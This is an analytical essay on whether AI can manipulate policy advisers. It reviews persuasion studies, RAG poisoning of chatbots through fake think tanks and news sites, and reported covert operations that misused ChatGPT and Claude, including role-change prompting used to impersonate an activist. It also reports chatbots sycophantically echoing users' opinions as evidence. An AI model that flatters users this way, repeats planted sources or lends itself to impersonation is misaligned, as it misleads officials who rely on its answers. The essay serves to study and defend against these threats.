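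Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, called the fears about AI and misinformation overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already abundant, free, and cheap to make, yet most people saw very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions sought most of them out. They argued that more supply would change little, because demand and attention limit how much misinformation people consume, and reaching people costs more than making the stories. They calculated that AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable content to shift the balance towards misleading content.

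Part of that paper is now out of date. Its authors doubted that language models could personalise messages well, partly because the models had no direct information about individual users. An AI agent can now look a person up. In a footnote, they also set aside the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then begin misinforming them, calling it "entirely speculative", so their argument does not cover the case of the false engineer.

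Events have mostly supported the skeptics on mass propaganda. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for Graphika, reviewed campaigns linked to Russia, China and others. AI had made the operations faster and larger, but the content was poor and its reach among real users was limited. One Russia-linked network ran more than 200 websites in 2025, and its operators sometimes left their instructions to the AI in the published articles. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy described a far more sophisticated campaign, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of one in operation.

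Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also cite research showing that people believe a claim more after hearing it repeatedly, but not if they distrust the source. If that holds for advisers, repeating a claim through five unknown institutes would do little to persuade them.

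Since then, the models have become much better at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI more persuasive than debate champions and professional canvassers, apparently because it delivers more information faster. Simon, one of the sceptics, accepted in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that the most advanced models can change opinions, but noted that experimenters had paid people to talk to them. In September 2026, Simon still thought that turning this ability into real influence might be harder (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*).

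In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) also concluded that AI's persuasive advantage probably does not carry over outside the lab. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and found no evidence of them.

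Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to achieve. They think AI will help most by making monitoring and production easier for actors with few resources. DiResta's October 2026 article opens with cases of this kind. Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles.

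But Graphika judges reach by public engagement, such as views and shares, so a campaign that targeted ten committee aides through private correspondence would leave almost no trace in this research. The lack of observed effects is good evidence about propaganda aimed at the public, but only weak evidence that advisers are hard to manipulate.

Propaganda aimed at the public has been short of attention, demand, distribution and trust, but in the aide's case only trust is still scarce. He is paid to pay attention to cranes, he wants facts about them by Thursday, and one email reaches him. Altay told *New Scientist*, as Brewminate reported, that the effects of chatbots on voters looked more like those of experts talking to people one on one than those of ordinary campaigning. Someone posing as an engineer would offer the aide that kind of conversation.

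The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that we should not expect people to change important behaviour after short exchanges with someone they have no reason to trust. But it also says persuasion is limited mainly by personal interaction time, which AI can supply in quantity. If both claims are right, most attempts to manipulate aides will fail early, and the main concern is the few that last several months.

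A campaign may also succeed without persuading anybody. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents Clemson University research on false stories about the Ukrainian president that a Russian campaign spread on social media. The researchers tracked Google searches to measure whether people had started looking into the stories. According to this account, Russian operations now rarely try to change beliefs and instead try to change what people talk about. In the harbour case, a campaign might only need to get the committee arguing about the cost to small ports, leaving no time to discuss remote access. However, the Clemson study concerned the public, and a committee chair controls her own agenda.

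### People who know one another

Hall and Deardorff describe lobbyists as specialists who often come from the same institutions as the officials they lobby and deal repeatedly with the same people. This makes their circles small and hard for outsiders to enter. Perhaps a few dozen people in the country work on port machinery and policy, for example, and several of them would know which engineers have worked where. They meet at hearings and conferences, and they expect to be lobbied.

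Even ordinary people seem fairly wary. Simon and Altay cite a combined analysis covering 194,000 people in 40 countries. Participants were good at spotting false news and, if anything, doubted true news too much. It would be surprising if aides were more trusting. However, the analysis did not test them, and judging a headline is different from judging a colleague.

Remote work has weakened this defence. Since the pandemic, it has been normal for staff and experts to exchange drafts and hold calls for months without meeting in person, particularly if one of them lives abroad. An engineer at a distant port would not have to explain why he is never in the capital. The defence is probably strongest in small, long-established fields and weakest in new ones, where most of the experts are newcomers.

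Expecting to be lobbied also helps mainly against people who ask for something. A retired engineer who corrects a footnote and asks for nothing in return doesn't resemble a lobbyist. Professionals' confidence that they would notice manipulation is also weak evidence that they would. Psychologists have long found that people believe others are more easily influenced than they are themselves. Simon and Altay use this to explain why the public overestimates AI propaganda, but it would equally explain a lobbyist's confidence.

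These defences all concern people the adviser might come to trust, but some of his information comes from software he already trusts. In the last weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. An aide who ignores a stranger's letter might still accept the same claim from the AI assistant on his computer.

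## The case that advisers' own AI tools are the weak point

If the committee aide asks a chatbot to brief him on port cranes, the manufacturer only has to get its claim into the answer and doesn't need a fake engineer. The aide is wary of strangers who write to him, but he chose the chatbot himself, and it has no obvious stake in cranes. For chatbots to be the weak point, staff have to use them for work that shapes policy, something has to slant the answers in a sponsor's favour, and the slanted answers have to change what staff think or write.

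### What staff use chatbots for

There is plenty of evidence that advisers use AI tools, at least in the United States Congress. In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. The garbled first line of its summary contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", because a staff member had pasted in an answer from Anthropic's chatbot. Luna was unembarrassed and said that most staff use AI. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff, which mostly support her claim.

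The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and staff now use about half of them. Both chambers also allow ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, while only the House allows Claude, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. One Republican aide told The Washington Post that he writes spending amendments with Copilot. His subcommittee used AI for ideas about which witnesses to call to a hearing and what to ask them. The choice of witnesses matters because they can influence legislation, as in the harbour story, where a witness supplied the sentence that limited the bill.

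Spending records understate this use. Gizmodo reported that CNBC had found $113,740 of House spending on AI vendors in 12 months, almost 90 per cent of it on ChatGPT. The count left out the Senate, free accounts and AI tools bundled into larger software contracts.

Some of these uses expose an office to outsiders more than others. Representative Julie Fedorchak's office has ChatGPT write briefing memos from its own database of legislation and constituent material, Quartz (2026) reported. A sponsor would have trouble planting anything there, except perhaps in letters from supposed constituents. Representative Mike Flood, by contrast, was working on a housing bill that passed this year when he asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes. That answer has to come from the model's training or the web.

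House guidance forbids staff to let a chatbot finalise legislation, but nobody The Washington Post asked could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking its AI rules. Most of the staff did not know the rules. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, told a House subcommittee in March that people at every session were unsure what they were allowed to do. State legislatures often have no AI rules. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, uses AI to research policy and write legislation. Under-resourced legislatures like South Dakota's have copied the most from lobbyists' model bills, so if chatbots start supplying the text instead, sponsors have good reason to target chatbots.

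Civil servants in Europe use similar tools. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, published in April 2026 by the German and Swiss research group AlgorithmWatch, gives several examples. Redbox, a chatbot the British government built for its officials, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, who sent about 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could by then get Copilot free. The Ministry of Justice arranged access to ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spent an hour or two a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry answered that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

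Replies like that leave outsiders unable to tell what officials ask chatbots. In response to a request by *New Scientist*, the government released seven questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, including one about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. It rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". Lobbying firms do not have to answer such requests, so nobody can say with much confidence how much lobbyists rely on chatbots.

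Showing that a chatbot changed a decision is harder still. AlgorithmWatch offers one possible case, which it admits cannot be proved. The formula that observers worked out from the American tariffs of April 2025 matched the one that several chatbots gave when asked how to solve trade deficits.

### How a planted claim gets into an answer

A sponsor can try to plant a claim in the text that developers use to train a model, but the planted pages have to get past the developers' filters, and any effect appears only when the next model comes out. A sponsor can influence answers faster through web search. Many chatbots look for relevant pages when a user asks a question and base their answer on what they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A page published on Monday can affect an answer on Tuesday without any change to the model.

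Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, calls the deliberate abuse of this "RAG poisoning". The techniques behind it are legal and common. More than 50 companies sell "generative engine optimisation", which helps clients' pages appear in chatbots' answers, much as older firms helped clients rank higher in search results.

AI tools are most likely to repeat planted pages when they can find little else on the subject. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated the false story about a Senate candidate when it was about a day old. The Council on Foreign Relations called this a "data void", a subject on which authoritative information does not exist yet, and noted that the Russian group may have benefited from the void without targeting chatbots. One of the tools was Copilot, which the House bought for its staff, although the House version refuses some political requests.

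A data void in the news usually closes within days, but one on a narrow policy question may never close. Perhaps a dozen good documents exist on remote access to port cranes, and the aide would have to pay for several. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, complains that news outlets in the United States and other democracies usually charge readers or block AI crawlers, while state media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China let the crawlers in. A free report from an invented centre for port security could therefore be the closest match a chatbot finds for the aide's question. This is an inference, as nobody seems to have tested chatbots on such questions. If it is right, advisers are more exposed than voters, who mostly ask about subjects that thousands of people write about.

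### What chatbots did with planted material

Miller's team at Demos, a British think tank, tested how five leading models handled material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation linked to the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Of 3,000 responses, 16.6 per cent fulfilled the operation's objective. Another 30.9 per cent engaged with its claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. The models cited its content through 437 different links, on sites that corroborated one another, so that one source looked like many. The team also audited the operation's pages and found that 98 per cent set no limit on how much text AI crawlers could take.

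The test covered only one operation's material, so it does not measure how often an ordinary question would turn up planted pages. The 30.9 per cent may also include answers that treated a claim sceptically but did not say who was behind it. That omission would still matter to an aide, who judges advice partly by its source.

The American midterm elections gave a better idea of ordinary use. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) described websites with names like "Peach State Bulletin" that the Israeli security firm VisionHeight had found in at least 14 states. Their 460 pages consist largely of statements that a candidate is the stronger choice for voters who care about housing, taxes or another issue, repeated hundreds of times with small changes. Hardly anyone would read this for long, but it closely matches the questions people ask chatbots.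 VisionHeight did not identify who ran the sites, but it confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search service, had cited one of them as its first source for an answer.

Two weeks later the American broadcaster NPR ran its own test, and Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT was picking up these sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses about competitive House races, roughly half of the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which has published 16 articles, all about McCann.

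NPR's result is more worrying than the Demos one, because a voter might well ask that question and nothing in the question pointed to the planted site. It also suggests that not all chatbots share the weakness. If Google's products could avoid the sites, the problem is how a particular product chooses its sources, and the aide's risk depends partly on which product his office bought.

### Sponsors who pay for it openly

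American law requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register as its agents and file their contracts. These filings show that at least one government has paid to influence what chatbots tell people. Brad Parscale, who once managed Donald Trump's re-election campaign, registered the firm Clock Tower X in September 2025 to work for Israel. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) quotes a contract for websites and content that would "deliver GPT framing results". The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that by the spring of 2026 the firm was running at least 11 websites that looked independent at first glance, including a supposed fact-checker and a research platform. Parscale confirmed that the sites were meant to influence chatbots, and said their contents were factual and the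 work was fully disclosed.

Clock Tower X (2026) later filed a schedule of payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026, or $31.5 million in all, with every payment labelled "digital advertising". Much of the money probably bought ordinary advertising, since the original contract promised 50 million views a month and aimed most of the content at young people.

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, the fake think tank that Orr Bueno described, is another Israeli project. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* points to signs that the site is written for machines. Every headline contains a question, and a special file makes the site easier for language models to read. Piro, the marketing firm that runs the institute, sells a service called "AI Story Optimization". However, the firm's registration papers, filed on the U.S. Department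 of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) and a companion form, do not mention chatbots. They include a $900,000 work order, $400,000 of it for producing videos. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* reports that Piro's co-founder told Politico that Israel had hired the firm to publish accurate information. ChatGPT and Perplexity both cited the institute in reply to neutral questions, according to Communicate Online's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?*

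The institute's work can look respectable. The Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) cites real papers, marks which are peer-reviewed and has a section on limitations. An aide who read it closely might notice a problem in the opening paragraph, which gives six models' scores as ranging from 0 to 76 per cent and "averaging 75.7%". Six scores with that range cannot have that average, and the six listed further down average about 51 per cent. The institute seems to have conflated two measures. The aide would also find Piro and the Israeli government's advertising agency named at the foot of the page.

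If he asked a chatbot for a summary instead, he would probably not see the arithmetic or the disclosure line at the foot. The sponsor can therefore obey the disclosure law and still be hidden from him, which gives it much the same advantage as a covert sponsor.

### Slant in the model itself

A chatbot can also favour one side without planted pages, because developers choose the text it learns from and which answers to reward. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* compared eight models' advice, all from models that are now old, on what a country should do in a crisis. Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 recommended escalation, while others, including versions of Claude and GPT, recommended reducing the conflict. Two ministries asking the same question could have received opposite advice because they had bought different software. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*,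 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, looked at requests for flyers and poems critical of governments. It concluded that products built on many major models could be accidentally spreading some governments' limits on criticism.

The developers have a stake in what Congress decides. OpenAI spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and Anthropic spent nearly $1.6 million, according to Quartz (2026). Both also supply chatbots to staff who work on AI bills. Their stake gives them a motive to slant the chatbots' answers about AI regulation, but does not show that they have done so.

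The user's prompt can also slant the answer. Training courses often advise officials to add context, such as whom a briefing is for. AlgorithmWatch wrote prompts of this kind, varied the details automatically and compared the answers. In one prompt, an analyst asks for help replying to a German politician's office, which wants an evidence-based view on AI regulation, and for a judgement on which position the evidence better supports. In the answer for Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, the evidence favoured strong regulation, while in the answer for Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, it favoured caution, both with "medium" confidence.

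AlgorithmWatch attributes this result to the change of politician, but the two emails in its published example also express different opinions. Esken's office writes that it supports strong regulation, and Merz's writes that it worries about sweeping rules. The chatbot may have agreed with whatever opinion it received, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, and might have done the same for any sender.

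Another test better isolates the effect of the source. AlgorithmWatch asked the chatbot to rate an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The argument scored 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The chatbot treated the unexpected source as a reason for doubt. Many people would reason the other way, since an argument that has persuaded its usual opponents is probably a good one. The group cautions that these were small tests and that similar changes often made no difference.

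A sycophantic AI tool would repeat the office's own opinion to the aide as if it were evidence. That would help a sponsor who already agrees with the chair and hinder one who wants to change her mind. In that respect, sycophancy resembles the legislative subsidy.

### Whether people follow a slanted assistant

The first experiments on this used models that are now obsolete. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way.

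*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested tasks closer to an aide's work. In the study, 299 Democrats and Republicans talked freely with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. They gave opinions on obscure political topics and, acting as mayor, divided money among services such as education and policing. Their opinions and budgets moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when it went against their own party. People who knew more about AI seemed to move somewhat less.

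Warning people about biased AI suggestions may not help much. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 participants, most of whom did not notice that the AI's suggestions were biased. Telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect. The bias does not have to be deliberate, either. HumanXAI (2026) describes a Yale study, published in March 2026, in which ordinary summaries by GPT-4o shifted readers' political opinions although nobody had asked it to persuade.

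The participants in these experiments were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results don't establish how far professionals would resist an AI's arguments. But the Fisher experiment is more relevant than it first appears, because it used obscure topics and the aide, though experienced in legislation, is new to the subject of cranes. The port operators' lobbyist, who knows what a crane costs, would be harder to influence.

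### How often it would work

*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against this view. The researchers tested four chatbots on claims from Kremlin disinformation. Only 5 per cent of the responses repeated the false claims, and 8 per cent referred to the Pravda network's sites, usually with a warning. These references mostly appeared where better sources were scarce, so the researchers attributed them to gaps in the available information and saw little sign of successful manipulation. Reporters at the Washington Examiner similarly could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of Parscale's sites.

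Results thus range from none of the answers to about half of them in NPR's test. The subject probably explains part of the gap, since journalists have written a great deal about Israel and Ukraine but very little about affordability in one Michigan district. The amount of coverage of cranes seems closer to the Michigan case.

The manufacturer could benefit even if its claim appeared in few answers. If each answer independently had a one in twenty chance of including the claim, an aide who asked ten relevant questions would have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But he would also have nine or so answers without it, and might wonder why. The manufacturer also could not choose which aide saw the claim or when, whereas a false engineer can at least time a message for the week of the vote.

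Staff can also check what AI tools tell them. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office requires AI training, bars staff from using AI to produce final documents and carries out unannounced inspections, and some other offices have banned the tools. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* proposes that officials record what they checked, changed and discounted in a chatbot's answer so that a colleague can challenge it. A simple check works well against planted pages, since anyone who opened the *Kalamazoo Beacon* would soon see that it covers only one man. Slant in the model is harder to catch because it may show only in what an answer emphasizes or omits, with no suspicious page to open. Staff also don't always check, and the person who filed Luna's amendment did not read even its first line.

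Developers can correct a fault in a chatbot for every user at once, which nobody can do with false friends. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources and works to make them rarer. Until a developer finds the fault, though, it affects every user. Suppose the lobbyist, the expert and the aide, none of whom has spoken to the manufacturer, all ask the same chatbot and then separately tell the chair, in good faith, that the exemption is safe. She would count three opinions, but they would amount to one at most, and to none if the claim was planted.

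Somebody also has to find the fault in time. Journalists and security firms test chatbots on elections and wars, where they expect interference, but few people would think to test them on a topic like cranes. A legislature's technology staff could do so by asking the approved chatbots each committee's current questions and checking which sites the answers cite.

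## What has been tried against policy circles

Since the middle of 2025, AI companies, a security firm, journalists and the FBI have described about a dozen covert operations that approached policy circles, imitated them, or used methods that would work on them. Most of the operators wanted secrets or money. A few wanted to change what officials and their advisers thought, but no published account shows that they changed a law or regulation. The reported use of AI ranges from holding whole conversations in a real man's name to none at all.

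### False institutes and borrowed experts

The Social Research Center presented itself as a specialist in the Indian diaspora and in India's relations with Latin America. Russian operatives apparently controlled it through a persona called "Mia Clark", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its Latin American researchers, who interviewed experts and compiled reports, seem to have worked for the operatives in good faith. OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" and did not attribute it to a particular group, but Antoniuk reports that some evidence pointed to Politology, also called La Compania, a reported successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations. The operation's main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of the work seemed designed to affect politics in Argentina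 and Bolivia.

AI did surprisingly little of this work. The employees seem to have written much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unidentified superior, and less often to fabricate "leaked" documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

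The Russians hired real people to make up for their persona's missing past, as they might have done in 1985. The case therefore shows that a front organisation can recruit honest researchers, but not that AI makes this cheaper. Neither Antoniuk nor NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) names an official who relied on the centre's research.

The same operators came closer to a decision-maker with a cruder trick. In internal reports, they claimed to have used a fake letter from a regional education authority in Peru to persuade some schools to hold activities on Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet did report one such event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right member of the European Parliament from Poland responded by proposing an entry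 ban on Bandera's declared supporters, according to NPR. Nothing suggests that anyone adopted the idea, and, as in the subsidy theory, the operation probably supplied material to someone who already leaned that way.

The International Burke Institute, the Russia-linked front that listed experts without their agreement, relied on copied articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a website that gave a street address in Israel and listed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky. At least three of those listed were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, and none of them had heard of the institute. Another listed author learned of it when Fortune (2026) asked her for comment, and some of the scholars on the site had died before it existed. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found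 34 of them elsewhere online. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

The institute published its own "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia and marked down Western countries. An index suits busy staff, who can quote a country's rank without reading how it was calculated. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the site, and few people saw them. ChatGPT did not produce the index reports or the articles. Meta, which disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram, found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites. The institute issued a statement defending its legitimacy as a think tank, but the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the statement did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

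OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. It could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. If they did attend conferences for the institute, it had got further into policy circles than its poor online reach suggests.

Editors have accepted articles from AI-assisted personas at least once. In an operation that OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", the operators posed as seven invented journalists and offered articles on the US-Iran conflict to small and medium-sized publications. About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and prepare pitches to editors. Their accounts appeared to originate in Iran, and the operation resembled the work of a commercial firm for hire, but OpenAI could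 not identify who ran it or who the client was. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write text that legitimate outlets would publish.

The personas lasted about 15 months, which suggests that professionals don't reliably spot a false correspondent. But an editor at a small site who gets a free article has less reason to check than an aide whose boss will have to defend a figure in public. And at the American site Daily Kos, one persona posted in a section where anyone can publish without review.

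### Files on legislators and words for witnesses

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most direct attempt to influence officials and links it with high confidence to government officials in the United Arab Emirates. One person ran the operation, using Claude through a private platform under the name "Deadshot". Standing instructions set out a campaign to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The operator compiled detailed files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on prominent journalists, and on United Nations special rapporteurs (independent investigators) who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

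The operator also created a front group that copied the identity of a real organisation and published human-rights reports under that identity. Claude wrote testimony for two named people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, under restrictions that kept any mention of the Emirates out of both speeches. Delegates would have taken the speakers for independent local witnesses. Anthropic does not say whether the two knew who had commissioned the testimony.

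Its account is inconsistent on whether they ever spoke. A list of trends describes the testimony as delivered in a live session, while the case study says only that the operator hoped for this and that Anthropic cannot confirm it. The case study is the better guide because it is more specific and more cautious. Anthropic also could not confirm that the files reached their intended recipients. A file on a legislator might be preparation for blackmail, lobbying, or a minister's lunch with her, and its existence alone doesn't show which.

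In a second case of speechwriting for officials, this time in the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to turn talking points into scripts and briefings, some intended for the president's spokesperson. Anthropic considers the operation Russian state-directed and connects the operator to Politology. Much of the material supported the country's government, so this is another case of helping an ally. Anthropic does not report whether the spokesperson used any of it.

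The 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, are hard to interpret. They reached Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, two Vanderbilt University researchers who later released them as *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, they include dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress. They also describe AI personas that adapt to a single target and were already in use in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and possibly in the United States. Benson told The Record that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had founded the company and that, according to the documents, it served national security goals.

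GoLaxy denied everything when the *New York Times* asked for comment. While the newspaper was preparing to publish, the researchers saw pages disappear from the company's website, including a section on its government relationships. The deletions look bad, but a firm might do the same after any leak. The documents are partly sales material, and sellers of influence have reason to exaggerate. Graphika also failed to find such a campaign in operation. The documents are therefore decent evidence that somebody wanted profiles of American legislators, but they do little to show that anyone has used them. The reported dossiers also cover the legislators themselves and other public figures, which is well short of knowing whom a committee chair talks to in private.

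The clearest example of AI impersonating a trusted contact comes from outside policy circles. Anthropic found people using Claude to impersonate a real Iranian activist on Telegram. They had it read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it for live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise he was being impersonated. The operators also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 of them at once and used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

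Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, and its political front. At least four people involved worked for the front's media outlets, though Anthropic could not verify how much the leadership controlled them.

This case answers the objection that a stranger would take years to earn the trust of a decision-maker's friends, because the operators took over trust that somebody else had earned. It is not known whether the conversations changed anyone's opinion. The contacts also lived under a government that arrests dissidents, so many of them could not easily have met the activist to compare notes, as the haulier in the harbour story could with the chair.

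### Messages from people the target would answer

Most of the remaining operators posed as important people. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (December 2025) warned that since at least 2023 people had been impersonating members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and others in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Their targets included officials' relatives and personal acquaintances. The impersonators opened with a subject the target knew well and quickly moved the conversation to an encrypted app. Some then asked about trade and security negotiations, offered a meeting with the president, or mentioned a possible seat on a company's board. They also asked for money, personal documents, access to contact lists, and introductions to people the target knew.

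In the case for targeting intermediaries, relatives and acquaintances are the least guarded targets, and someone who asks for an introduction is trying to get closer to another person. But the FBI does not name a sponsor, give a number of victims, or mention any attempt to change what a target believed about a policy. Its examples fit fraud and intelligence-gathering, possibly by several unconnected groups.

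In the summer of 2025, suspected Chinese hackers sent emails in the name of Representative John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on competition with China. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* reports that the emails went to business groups, Washington law firms, think tanks, government agencies and at least one foreign government, shortly before U.S.-China trade talks in Sweden. The emails asked for comments on an attached draft of legislation, which contained spyware. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that investigators had traced the spyware to a group tied to China's Ministry of State Security.

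The sender knew roughly who advises on trade policy, and knew that these people are used to commenting on drafts. A request for its views from a committee chair is flattering to a law firm, and few firms would ignore the email.

TA419, the China-aligned group that impersonated former American officials to reach policy researchers, used similar flattery. In July 2026, it emailed experts under the names of Lynne Parker, a former senior White House science adviser, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker, inviting them to join a nonexistent AI policy committee or contribute to a report on export controls. In February, according to Otto, the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military's use of Claude, then a very controversial subject. In its first messages, the group asked only for a reply. It later sent a link to a fake login page.

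Proofpoint, the security firm that investigated, named no victims and did not say whether the group got into any accounts. It did not directly link the activity to the Chinese government, which has repeatedly denied conducting cyber espionage. Otto and Axios report no use of AI by either set of hackers. The incidents therefore show what people could already do by hand to targets whom an AI-assisted operation might also want, but they do not prove what AI can do to policy circles.

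The operators of "VAGue Focus", a likely Chinese operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), used ChatGPT to translate and polish messages from three supposed organisations, including a European news outlet and a consultancy in Turkey called Visionary Advisory Group. In their prompts, they described the organisations as fronts for collecting intelligence. The consultancy's messages offered $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic and financial policy. Other messages offered money for classified documents.

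The operators also had ChatGPT translate letters to a US senator about the nomination of an administration official. Among these cases, this is the only documented use of AI to prepare a covert approach to a specific type of decision-maker about a specific pending decision. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the letters. Judging by the operators' prompts, few of the people they approached for information replied. The operation had only nine X accounts and one website, whose English contact page had a menu item in Chinese.

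OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar operation, "Silver Lining Playbook". People using accounts that probably originated in China drafted emails to American state officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. OpenAI thought the drafts resembled social engineering, the practice of deceiving people into handing over information or access. State officials make sense as targets because they have fewer security staff than senators and may be flattered by interest from abroad. The same users also asked ChatGPT about software that swaps faces in images.

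### Stealing secrets and changing policy

The operators' eventual requests are the best guide to their aims. TA419 wanted logins, and the false Moolenaar wanted people to open an infected file. The FBI's impersonators asked for cash, documents and contacts. There is no sign in any account that any of them urged a target to support or oppose a policy. "VAGue Focus" combined espionage with attempts at influence, but the paid interviews and the offers for classified papers suggest that espionage was its main aim. The Emirati case, the Russian institutes and the Iranian articles were attempts to influence opinion or policy, though the Russian and Iranian operators wrote largely for the general public. The evidence that anyone has used AI to influence decision-makers or the people who inform them directly is therefore limited to the Emirati files and testimony, the material for the Central African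 spokesperson and the letters to the senator.

Espionage can succeed if an expert trusts a stranger just long enough to click a link. Manipulating her advice takes more, because she has to keep believing a claim, repeat it to colleagues and defend it when they object. A group that is good at getting experts to click may therefore be no good at changing their minds.

Spies also have a reason not to try to influence policy. A state that can read an adviser's mail can keep track of her country's negotiating position, and it would risk losing that access if it also used it to push an opinion and someone became suspicious. In the trade talks, knowing what American business groups would accept was probably more useful to China than having one more person urge them to accept it.

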